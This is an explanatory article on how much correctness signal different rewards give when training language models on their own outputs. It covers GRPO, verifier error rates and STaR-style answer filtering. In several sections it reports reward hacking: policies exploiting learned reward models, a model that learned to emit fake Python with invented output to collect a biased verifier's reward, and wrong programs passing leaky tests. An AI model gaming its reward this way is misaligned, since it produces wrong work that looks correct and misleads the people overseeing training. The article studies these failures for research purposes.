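# Training language models on answer-filtered samples, AI judgements and majority votes: how much correctness signal each supplies

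## Training a model on its own answers: the two extremes

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) after a given text. Developers first train it on a very large amount of mostly human writing, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. In this second stage, more and more of the training text comes from the model itself. The model answers a set of questions, a procedure labels some of the answers as good, and training makes those answers more probable.

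Training a model on its own answers is attractive mainly because it is cheaper. Experts charge for worked solutions, and the hardest problems may have no solution to buy, whereas a model's own attempts require only computing time. But many of the attempts are wrong, and what the model can learn from them depends on how well the deciding procedure separates right attempts from wrong ones.

### Sampling, and two ways of learning from the samples

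Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. To sample a response, the software picks a token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the response ends. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. Values above 1 even out the probabilities, and values below 1 exaggerate the differences between them. Because the picks are random, the same prompt can yield different responses.

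Take the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" and suppose that eight responses come back, each with some working and a final answer. Three end in 408, which is right. Four end in 398 and one in 418. (Current models rarely miss anything this easy, but small numbers keep the bookkeeping visible.)

One way to learn from the eight responses is fine-tuning, which means keeping some of them and adjusting the model's parameters to make their tokens more probable, as if a human had written them. If only the three responses ending in 408 are kept, the other five have no effect. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions, one that samples once from the starting model and one that keeps drawing new samples from the model as it trains. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compared them on a model with 1.3 billion parameters.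 The two versions performed about equally early in training, but drawing new samples did clearly better later, once the model had moved away from its starting point.

The other way is reinforcement learning. Each response receives a number, the reward, and the update pushes in the direction

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) \,\right]$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the policy and $r(y)$ is its reward. High-reward responses gain probability at the expense of the rest. Fine-tuning on fresh, kept samples is the same formula with a reward of 1 for every kept response and 0 for every discarded one, so the two ways are closer than they look. The main practical difference is that reinforcement learning can also attach negative weights, and so push a wrong response down directly.

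### GRPO in four steps

Many of the experiments on these rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, or a close variant of it. For each prompt it works like this:

1. Sample a group of $G$ responses from the policy. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 per question.
2. Score each response, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, is the response's advantage.
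4. Update the parameters so that tokens in responses with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in responses with a negative advantage less so. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability very far in one update, and many versions add a penalty (the KL penalty) for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

With a reward of 1 for the answer 408 and 0 for any other, the group of eight has a mean reward of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.48. Each right response then has an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a right response counts for more when it is rarer. The advantages in a group always sum to zero (*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2026), so one response can rise only relative to the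 others.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the mean, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantage to zero in this case. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when every advantage is zero, the reward-driven part of the objective is constant, so its gradient vanishes and only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts on the model. This happens whether the eight responses were all right or all wrong. The all-wrong case is arguably a waste, because a reliable checker has given eight accurate verdicts and GRPO can't use them, since it only compares responses within a group.

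As a model improves, more prompts produce groups of answers that are all correct, so less of each batch is useful for training. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, therefore discards prompts whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with both correct and wrong answers. Adding this step to the otherwise complete recipe raised the score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for school students, from 42 to 50 percent.

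### Three scores: pass@1, pass@k and maj@k

Experiments report the effect of such training with three scores. Pass@1 is the probability that a single sampled response is right, which the eight responses above put at 3/8. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is right. The usual way to estimate it comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021): draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute

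$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n without replacement are all wrong. In the example, pass@4 is 1 − 5/70, or about 0.93. The more obvious shortcut, $1-(1-3/8)^4$, gives 0.85 and underestimates pass@k on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimate assumes the n samples are independent draws for the same prompt and n is reasonably large relative to k.

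Maj@k measures whether the most frequent final answer among k samples is right. Here maj@8 is zero, because four samples answer 398 and only three give the right answer. So a model can have a pass@4 of 0.93 on a problem and still fail it by majority. A high pass@k shows that the model can produce the right answer, but someone still has to recognise it among the samples. Maj@k doesn't need that help to choose an answer, because it only counts how often each one appears.

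*DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning raised maj@k but not pass@k on two mathematics benchmarks. The paper interprets this as a sign that training made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, with little sign of new ability.

### Two extremes

At one extreme, an outside program decides which of the eight responses are good by multiplying 17 by 24 and comparing each answer with the result, 408. This is external verification. The verdict doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it would be the same even if all eight responses agreed on 398. Running code against tests and checking a formal proof are also external verification. These checks can be wrong, since a test suite can miss a bug, but their information about correctness comes from outside the policy.

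The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained a base model with GRPO, using 16 samples per question. It rewarded final answers that matched a key, code that passed test cases, and correct formatting. Pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and a majority vote over the trained model's samples reached 86.7 percent. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in this run because it had seen policies exploit such models' mistakes during large-scale training.

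How strict the check is also matters. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) trains a code model for several rounds on its own programs that pass an execution check. Improvement on held-out tasks rose roughly linearly with the share of admitted programs that were correct, over a range from one quarter to all of them. A strict check with a sampling budget of 8 beat a looser one with a budget of 32.

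At the other extreme nobody checks anything, and the model trains on all eight responses. This is generator echo. In the formula above it amounts to a reward of 1 for everything, and the expected update is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y)\right] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 whatever the parameters are. On average the model stays where it is. What remains is the luck of the draw: if the policy's true probability of answering 408 was 0.4, a training set with three such answers in eight pulls it slightly down. Over many rounds this kind of noise can build up, and *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) reviews a line of work in which models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output get worse. Filtering changes the picture. *Statistical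 Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of generated data clearly beat the unfiltered whole, and in some settings beat the full human-written dataset as well.

Training on the model's own confidence also counts as echo. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists several such rewards, including the average log-probability of the response's own tokens. Unlike plain retraining, these rewards change the policy, but the direction of the change depends only on what the policy already favours, which in the example is probably 398.

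However, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, improved models by fine-tuning them on unchecked samples of the models' own code. Pass@1 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, rose from 42.4 to 55.3 percent. The result is consistent with the derivation, which assumes that the samples come from the unmodified policy. Zhang and colleagues sampled at a shifted temperature and cut off improbable tokens, so the training data followed a different distribution. Training on this data removed unlikely tokens that would break a program, but kept the alternatives at points where several continuations are reasonable. Adjusting the original model's temperature did not reproduce the gain, and its pass@1 stayed between 41.3 and 43.5 percent across the settings they tried.

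Their stress test makes it hard to credit correct training examples for the gain. At a temperature of 2 with no cut-off, about 62 percent of the samples contained no extractable code and many of the others turned into gibberish, yet pass@1 rose to 48.1. Nothing in this procedure distinguishes a right program from a wrong one, so the improvement must come from ability the model already had but ordinary sampling didn't fully use.

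The effect is not reliable, though. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own unfiltered code, and it then scored below the starting model on both held-out coding benchmarks. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which may explain part of the difference, but the training problems and the model differed too. A rise in accuracy after self-training does not by itself show that the reward carried any information about correctness.

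### What lies between, and four questions to ask of it

Four sources of reward fall between the outside program and the echo. Answer-filtered self-training, as in STaR, fine-tunes a model on its own solutions whose final answers match an answer key, so the key checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model scores or compares the responses. In self-rewarding training, the same model writes and grades the responses. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to every response whose final answer is the most frequent among the model's own samples and 0 to the rest. In the example, it would reward 398.

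The first question about any of these methods is where its verdict on an answer comes from. An answer key may contain facts that the model lacks, whereas a majority vote draws only on the model's own samples. If the vote helps, the reason must be how it combines those samples.

The reward's accuracy also matters, specifically on the responses this policy produces. A judge that catches another model's errors may still miss this one's, which can be subtler or of a kind the judge also makes. One convenient measure is Youden's index, the share of correct responses that receive the reward minus the share of incorrect ones that do. A reward need not be perfect, since human labels also contain errors. *DeepSeekMath* cites an estimate that about 20 percent of the annotations in PRM800K, a carefully labelled set of reasoning steps, are incorrect.

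Two rewards with the same accuracy can have very different effects, depending on whether their mistakes repeat across problems. An update adds up contributions from many prompts, so random mistakes partly cancel and mostly slow learning down, while a shared error, such as a preference for long answers, pushes the model in the same direction on every prompt. For the helpfulness reward in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used a language model to compare pairs of responses. It guarded against shared errors by having the model judge each pair four times with the order randomised, and by keeping the preferred and rejected responses comparable in length across the dataset.

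Finally, a reward that is accurate at the start of training may become less accurate later. Training raises the probability of any response that scores well, including wrong ones that score well by mistake. The model then produces more of these errors, a problem called reward hacking. DeepSeek had this problem with its learned preference rewards, and in the last reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* it used them only for the final 400 of 1,700 training steps.

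## How to measure the correctness signal in a reward

To measure how well a reward separates right responses from wrong ones, one needs a batch of the policy's own responses and a trusted label for each, from an answer key or a careful human reader. The two shares that make up Youden's index are the true positive rate (TPR), the share of right responses that earn the reward, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong ones that do:

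$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that rewards everything or tosses a coin has a J of 0, because it rewards right and wrong responses at the same rate. A negative J means that wrong responses earn the reward more often than right ones. Among the eight answers to 17 × 24, for example, a majority vote rewards none of the three responses ending in 408 and four of the five others, so its TPR is 0, its FPR is 0.8 and its J is −0.8.

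### Why accuracy on a benchmark is a different quantity

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR), where p is the share of responses that are right. A verifier's accuracy can therefore change from one set of problems to another even when its TPR and FPR stay the same.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from safety testing in which 8.3 percent of 1,000 responses break a rule and count as positives. Judge A catches 76 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 15 percent of the harmless responses. Judge B catches 57 percent and wrongly flags 8 percent. Judge A has the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49, but judge B has the higher accuracy, 90 percent to 85. A judge that never flagged anything would be more accurate than either, at about 92 percent, but its J would be zero.

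Accuracy can hide a high FPR in the same way during training. *TRUER* (2026) audits a majority-vote reward during the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Near the end of training, the reward agreed with true correctness on 94.2 percent of responses, but 82 percent of its errors were rewards for wrong answers. The FPR depends on how many answers were wrong. If the policy was right on 80 percent of its samples (an invented figure, for illustration), the reward went to nearly a quarter of the wrong ones.

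TPR and FPR do not change with p alone, but they are averages over particular responses, and different models make different mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, reports that the FPR of one verifier that works without reference answers rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the model that wrote the responses got stronger. The same verifier rejected 49 percent of the correct responses in the hardest quarter of the problems, against 0.6 percent in the easiest. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a verifier whose TPR on a static test rose from 0.49 to 0.62 after fine-tuning, but the improvement did not carry over to long reinforcement learning.

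### How many of the kept samples are right

The simplest way to use a verdict is as a filter: keep the responses that earn the reward and discard the rest. A share p × TPR of all responses is right and passes the filter, and a share (1 − p) × FPR is wrong and passes anyway. The proportion of right responses in the filtered set, its purity, is therefore

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{p\,\text{TPR}}{p\,\text{TPR} + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}}$$

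A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 has a J of 0.7. On problems where 30 percent of the policy's samples are right, the purity is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or about 66 percent. On harder problems, where only 5 percent are right, the same verifier gives a purity of 0.045/(0.045 + 0.19), or about 19 percent, so about four out of five kept samples are wrong. Drawing more samples doesn't raise the purity, because the proportion of wrong ones stays the same. To reach 90 percent purity on the harder problems with the same TPR, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.005.

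The filter multiplies the odds that a response is right by TPR/FPR, which is 4.5 here, whatever the starting odds. Purity therefore depends on the ratio of the two rates, while J is their difference, so the two measures can rank verifiers differently. A verifier with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0 also has a J of 0.7, but every response it keeps is right. In the example from Collot and colleagues, 41 percent of the responses that judge B flags are real violations, against 32 percent for judge A. Judge B is therefore the better choice for collecting a clean set of flagged responses, despite its lower J. Collot and colleagues recommend J for comparing how often several models misbehave, where the difference a judge measures between two models equals J times the true difference.

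A third measure comes from information theory. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Write $h(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$ for the uncertainty about an event of probability x, and q for the share of all responses that the verifier rewards, $q = p\,\text{TPR} + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}$. On average, one verdict then carries

$$I = h(q) - p\,h(\text{TPR}) - (1-p)\,h(\text{FPR})$$

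bits about whether the response is right. For the example verifier this is 0.977 − 0.646, or about 0.33 bits, when 30 percent of samples are right, and 0.787 − 0.709, or about 0.08 bits, when 5 percent are. Even a perfect verifier would supply only 0.88 and 0.29 bits in these two cases, because a policy that is almost always wrong leaves little uncertainty for a verdict to remove. Most of the drop is therefore due to the difficulty of the problems. The verifier's own mistakes account for the rest: it delivers 37 percent of the available information on the easier problems and 27 percent on the harder ones.

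### What GRPO does with an imperfect verifier

A filter acts once, whereas reinforcement learning applies the same verifier thousands of times to a policy that keeps changing. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where this leads under GRPO. In their simplest model, a prompt offers the policy two options, a right answer with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. (Their paper tracks the share of wrong answers, so the signs below are reversed.) The derivation has three steps:

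1. A right response earns an average reward of TPR and a wrong one an average of FPR, so the gap between them is J. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which makes the gap in advantage J/σ.
2. The policy gradient multiplies this gap by p(1 − p), because a comparison between two options teaches little when one of them hardly ever appears.
3. The gradient acts on the model's internal scores. Converting a change in score into a change in probability brings in p(1 − p) a second time.

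With η for the learning rate, the average drift is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive when p is strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines which way the policy moves. It moves towards always being right if J is positive and towards always being wrong if J is negative. If J is zero, the policy has no average drift and changes only through sampling noise. Rad and colleagues summarise their conclusion as "rate, not fate": an imperfect verifier with a positive J changes the speed of learning but not the final result.

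Their rule of thumb is that training with a verifier whose J is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. This is only approximate because σ in the equation also depends on the verifier and on p. For the verifier with a J of 0.7, the equation gives 65 percent of the perfect verifier's speed when p is 0.3 and only 36 percent when p is 0.05. The end of training can be slower still, because the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t if the verifier rejects some right answers, compared with 1/t² if it is perfect.

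The claim about the final result also requires training without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy settles where the reward's effect balances the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Noise weakens the reward's effect, so the policy ends up closer to the reference model and its final accuracy is lower, even in theory.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 Python problems, with no KL penalty. They ran the real tests on each program, then randomly flipped the verdicts at chosen rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved 12.8 percent of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

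| TPR | FPR | J | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly steep for so small a negative value, and part of it may be an artefact. A failing policy may write longer responses, and the training software gave zero reward to any response over the length limit, which pushes J down further. The evidence for the "same final result" claim is much weaker. The runs with a J of 0.7 were still 2.2 points behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where the curves would end.

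Of the two verifiers with a J of 0.3, the one that missed 70 percent of right programs did better than the one that accepted 70 percent of wrong ones. The drift equation predicts this for early training. At a p of 0.128, it gives the first verifier more than twice the speed of the second, because σ is much smaller when rewards are rare. The first verifier also has higher purity, since every program it rewards is right, compared with about 17 percent of those the second rewards.

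### Where the assumptions fail

The prediction depends on assumptions that random flips satisfy by construction. One is that some of the policy's samples are right, because the drift is zero at p = 0. This limits a perfect verifier as much as an AI-made reward. The equation also describes a single prompt, so J has to be positive on that prompt, which a positive average over many prompts doesn't guarantee. A majority vote has a J of 1 on a prompt where the leading answer is right and some others are wrong. Its J is negative where the leading answer is wrong but some samples are right, as with 17 × 24.

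The prediction makes two further assumptions that cause more trouble for AI judges and votes. The first is that TPR and FPR stay constant throughout training, although the equation still gives the direction at each moment if they drift. The second is that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the response is right. A judge that favors a certain style violates the second assumption from the start, and violates the first as soon as the policy picks up that style.

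Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately introduced such mistakes. They trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, with a verifier that was perfect except for one rule, such as rewarding any response that contained a certain word. The larger model, OLMo3-7B, started with a pass@1 of 16 percent and reached 93.5 percent with the clean verifier. It still reached 87.4 percent when the verifier randomly rewarded half of all wrong answers. When the verifier rewarded any response containing "Certainly", the model reached 54.3 percent, and when the word was "python", it fell to 2 percent.

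The "python" result is a counterexample to the rule that the sign of J decides the outcome. Right answers always earned the reward in that run, so TPR was 1 and J could not fall below zero, yet accuracy collapsed. The model had started to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, which earned the reward every time. Working out the sum in the ordinary way earned it only about one time in five at the start. Training therefore favoured the Python style, in which right and wrong answers earned the same reward. "Certainly" did less damage because the model could put it in front of a sound calculation.

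The starting FPR did not predict these results well. One verifier accepted answers close to the true value, and its FPR rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, after which learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, keeping only answers on one side of the true value. This verifier made strictly fewer mistakes at first, but the final result was worse, apparently because the one-sided range pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Wrong rejections did less harm. When a verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost as usual.

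### A grid of error rates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each. The reward was the fraction of tests passed. In their main experiment, they inverted every test result for a group of responses at once, with a probability that they varied between runs. When they inverted up to 20 percent of groups (a J of 0.6), scores late in training stayed within one point of clean training, and at 30 percent they were about two points lower. The best score fell from 0.900 with no noise to 0.817 at 40 percent and 0.599 at 50 percent. The validation set had only 90 problems, and at 20 percent the confidence interval for the difference from clean training ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so Plesner and colleagues do not claim a general tolerance threshold.

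Whole-group inversion is mild noise for GRPO. It reverses the sign of every advantage in the group but not its size, so the average advantage only shrinks, multiplied by one minus twice the noise rate. At a noise rate of 10 percent, flipping single responses or single test results gave lower scores than inverting whole groups, although most of these comparisons used one or two runs.

In a second experiment, Plesner and colleagues varied the two error rates separately, setting the false positive rate and the false negative rate (1 − TPR) each to 5, 15, 30, 40 or 50 percent, for 25 combinations. The best score was between 0.860 and 0.906 in 21 of them. In the other four, where both rates were 40 or 50 percent, it was 0.851 at a J of 0.2, 0.843 and 0.823 at a J of 0.1, and 0.781 at a J of 0.

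The reward in the last cell still contained some information, so the rise from the untrained model's 0.487 to 0.781 does not show strong learning from pure noise. A response without a code block always received −0.25, whatever the noise did to the test results. This penalty still distinguished correct from incorrect formatting, and early in training many responses ran out of room before finishing. The 0.781 is also a peak score, which can reflect a lucky checkpoint, and all the runs in the grid used the same random seed. In the main experiment, the setting with the same two rates averaged 0.599 over four seeds.

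The grid can't show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm, either. Its noise came from two random decisions per group, one that turned all passes into failures and one that turned all failures into passes. If only one occurred, all the test-based rewards in the group became equal and gave GRPO no training signal. If both occurred, the rewards were inverted. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the probabilities of these outcomes, so any difference between cells with swapped rates is due to chance. The grid doesn't test for collapse, because no cell has a J below zero. It supports only the narrower claim that a model of this size can learn short programming tasks from a reward with many errors, provided that the errors are redrawn each time and J is clearly positive.

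Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.871, while training with a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652. Both judges had a TPR above 90 percent on the responses of the policy they were training, so a high TPR alone did not prevent the decline.

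### Real test suites also reward wrong programs

Artificial noise gives a wrong program a new chance of reward each time it is scored, while a real test suite with a gap accepts the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public collections of coding tasks in which 25 to 28.5 percent of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. External verification therefore also produces false positives.

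Zhang measured how this affects training, in a study that recorded its main hypotheses and thresholds before the results came in. Two sets of runs trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps of GRPO. In one set, the reward came from the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it came from roughly a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Zhang scored both sets on tasks outside the training set, using the larger type of test suite.

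The model trained on the weak tests collected 8.37 points more reward in training, but on the held-out tasks it was only 0.20 points behind, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the gap. About 15 percent of the programs that earned the weak tests' reward failed the larger suite. Some of these programs were correct but failed because the larger suite has faults. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 cases and judged about 48 percent to be wrong, which means roughly 7 percent of the programs the weak tests rewarded were wrong.

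On tasks where the weak tests had let wrong programs through before training, 46 percent of the rewarded programs failed the larger suite, compared with 2 percent on the other tasks. Sixteen samples per task from the untrained model were enough to predict this pattern well. The share of false positives among rewarded programs did not grow during training, nor did it in 800-step runs with two other small models. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so the tests seem to have let existing mistakes through without training the policy to exploit their gaps.

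This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary test suites, but the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, the programs were short, and the study could not reliably detect a loss of less than 1.5 points. A stronger policy in a longer run has more opportunity to find a gap in the tests and can gain more from exploiting it.

### Random error and shared error

The test suites and the word "python" both produced recurring mistakes. A gap in the tests for one exercise rewards one kind of wrong program on that exercise but does little to encourage any particular behaviour on the next. The word "python" triggered a reward for the same behaviour on every problem, so its mistakes were shared errors, which, unlike random errors, push the model in the same direction each time.

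J doesn't distinguish random verifier errors from errors that depend on a feature such as answer length. Suppose that half of a policy's wrong responses are long and half are short, and that two verifiers each reward 20 percent of the wrong responses and 90 percent of the right ones. The first picks the wrong responses at random, while the second rewards 40 percent of the long ones and none of the short ones. At the start, the two have the same J, purity and number of bits per verdict. But the second verifier favours length on every prompt, so the policy can learn to write longer responses. Once 90 percent of the policy's wrong responses are long, the second verifier's FPR is 36 percent and its J has dropped from 0.7 to 0.54, while the first verifier's rates haven't changed. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) uses length in the same way, as the rule that turns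 random label flips into shared ones.

A shared error does more damage when the policy can exploit it more easily. Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that rewarded wrong answers whose length fell within a set interval. The policy often failed to hit the interval, and the FPR mostly stayed below 0.3, though it rose to around 0.5 with wider intervals. At the start of training, a single FPR for the whole batch would not reveal such a rule. Measured separately for long and short wrong responses, the FPR would be 20 percent for both groups with the first verifier above, but 40 percent for long responses and 0 for short ones with the second.

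## Keeping only solutions with the right final answer

Many question sets come with answers but no worked solutions, like a textbook that prints only the final results at the back. Answer-filtered self-training turns such a set into training data. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced the best-known version, the Self-Taught Reasoner. It works like this:

1. Write about ten example questions with step-by-step reasoning (a rationale) and an answer. Put them in front of each new question, so that the model imitates the format. This is few-shot prompting.
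2. Have the current model answer every question once, always taking the most probable next token.
3. Keep the solutions whose final answer matches the key.
4. For each question the model got wrong, ask again with the right answer in the prompt as a hint. Keep the new solution if it ends in that answer, but remove the hint from the training copy, as if the model had needed no help. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalization.
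5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model, not the latest version, on everything kept. Starting afresh limits overfitting.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the new model until accuracy stops improving.

### The policy gradient behind the filter, and what the hint changes

Without step 4, STaR approximates the policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zelikman and colleagues point out that this is an approximation because STaR takes the model's single most probable solution instead of a random sample and makes many updates on the same batch.

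A question that the model never gets right adds nothing to this gradient, so learning stops once the model solves no new questions. Rationalization avoids this by adding the key's answer $y$ to the prompt as a hint, so the model samples its reasoning $r$ from $\pi(r\mid x,y)$ instead of $\pi(r\mid x)$, where $x$ is the question. A standard correction for this change of distribution would weight each solution by how probable it is without the hint. STaR gives hinted solutions full weight, which pushes the model towards arguments it would rarely produce by itself.

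The hint also weakens the filter. A model that has read the answer can give it regardless of its reasoning, so a correct final answer is weak evidence that the reasoning is correct. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried rationalization in preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data* and got substantially more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning. They left rationalization out of their method.

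### What STaR achieved, and where it failed

Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, to add two numbers of up to five digits, writing out the sum column by column. It initially got fewer than 1 percent of two-digit sums right. One round with rationalization raised this to 32 percent, and after 16 rounds overall accuracy was 89.5 percent. A comparison model trained on 10,000 sums without any working reached 76.3 percent. Without the hints used in rationalization, the model mostly learned one length at a time, doing badly on three-digit sums until it could do two-digit ones.

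CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, gave these results:

| Model and training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, few-shot prompt with rationales | 36.6% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% |
| GPT-J, STaR without rationalization | 68.8% |
| GPT-J, STaR with rationalization | 72.5% |
| GPT-3 (about 30 times larger), fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0% |

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, STaR scored 10.1 percent without hints and 10.7 percent with them, compared with 5.8 percent for fine-tuning on answers alone. Hinted solutions covered only 0.5 percent of the training questions, so they are unlikely to have made much difference. These scores are all somewhat inflated because Zelikman and colleagues ran each experiment until its score levelled off and reported the best result.

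The method failed with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on arithmetic. If a model almost never reaches a right answer, the filter has almost nothing to keep. Right answers can also be too easy to reach by luck. Zelikman and colleagues warn that on tasks with a high chance score, such as yes-or-no questions, many poor rationales pass the filter, and they call removing these an open problem. Sampling at a higher temperature (0.5 or 0.7) also produced more right answers with bad reasoning, and in arithmetic the written working drifted into nonsense. Later projects sampled at 0.7 and still improved their models, but those models were stronger to begin with.

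### The key checks the answer, not the reasoning

A correct answer key has a Youden's index of 1 as a check on final answers, provided the program reads the answers properly. But fine-tuning makes every token in a kept solution more probable, and most of those tokens are reasoning, so we can also treat the key as a verifier of reasoning. If a sound solution ends in the right answer with probability α, and an unsound one does with probability β, the key's index for reasoning is α − β.

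Suppose that a model reasons soundly on 40 percent of questions, always reaching the right answer when it does, and guesses on the other 60 percent. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time. The filter keeps the 40 percent that are sound and another 15 percent that are lucky, so 15/55, or 27 percent, of the kept solutions are unsound. This is the purity formula again, with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.25. The share depends heavily on the number of options and on how often the model reasons soundly:

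| Answer format | Unsound share of kept solutions, if 40% of attempts are sound | If 10% are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 43% | 82% |
| Four options | 27% | 69% |
| Five options | 23% | 64% |
| Free-form, a guess is right 1 time in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

On CommonsenseQA, simple tricks such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question raise accuracy from the 20 percent expected by chance to about 30 percent. If 40 percent of attempts were sound and the rest used such tricks, 31 percent of the kept solutions would be unsound.

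The free-form row is less reassuring than it looks because it rests on the assumption that a model without a sound argument picks a number at random. In practice, unsound solutions are often more likely than a random guess to reach the right answer. A model may work out the first few cases and give the pattern as the general answer, or make an error that doesn't affect the result.

### How many accepted solutions are unsound?

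In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students with competition experience read solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for right answers. The problems, from olympiads and similar sources, had free-form answers. Of 146 solutions, 117 ended in the right answer, but the students judged the reasoning sound in only 49.6 percent of those 117. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 solutions had the right answer, but none had sound reasoning.

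Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, report a much milder problem. They collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They located the first false step in each by combining physicists' annotations with a debate between AI models. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained an error. In 8 of these, the model had repaired the error or made it while exploring an approach. Another 7 errors were in side remarks, and 7 were calculation slips that did not affect the result. Only 2 solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the model had to say whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute is fitted to the bridge. It correctly answered "down", but its argument was about an amplitude.

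The models and subjects differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how each study defined an error. Guo and colleagues required every step to follow from the previous ones, so a missing justification made a solution unsound, and they had a separate category for answers guessed from examples. Yeadon and colleagues did not count an omitted proof as an error if the claim was plausible. A missing proof is a serious fault in olympiad mathematics but a minor one in much of physics. Yeadon and colleagues' annotators also had the reference answers, which could have made subtle errors in right-answer solutions easier to miss.

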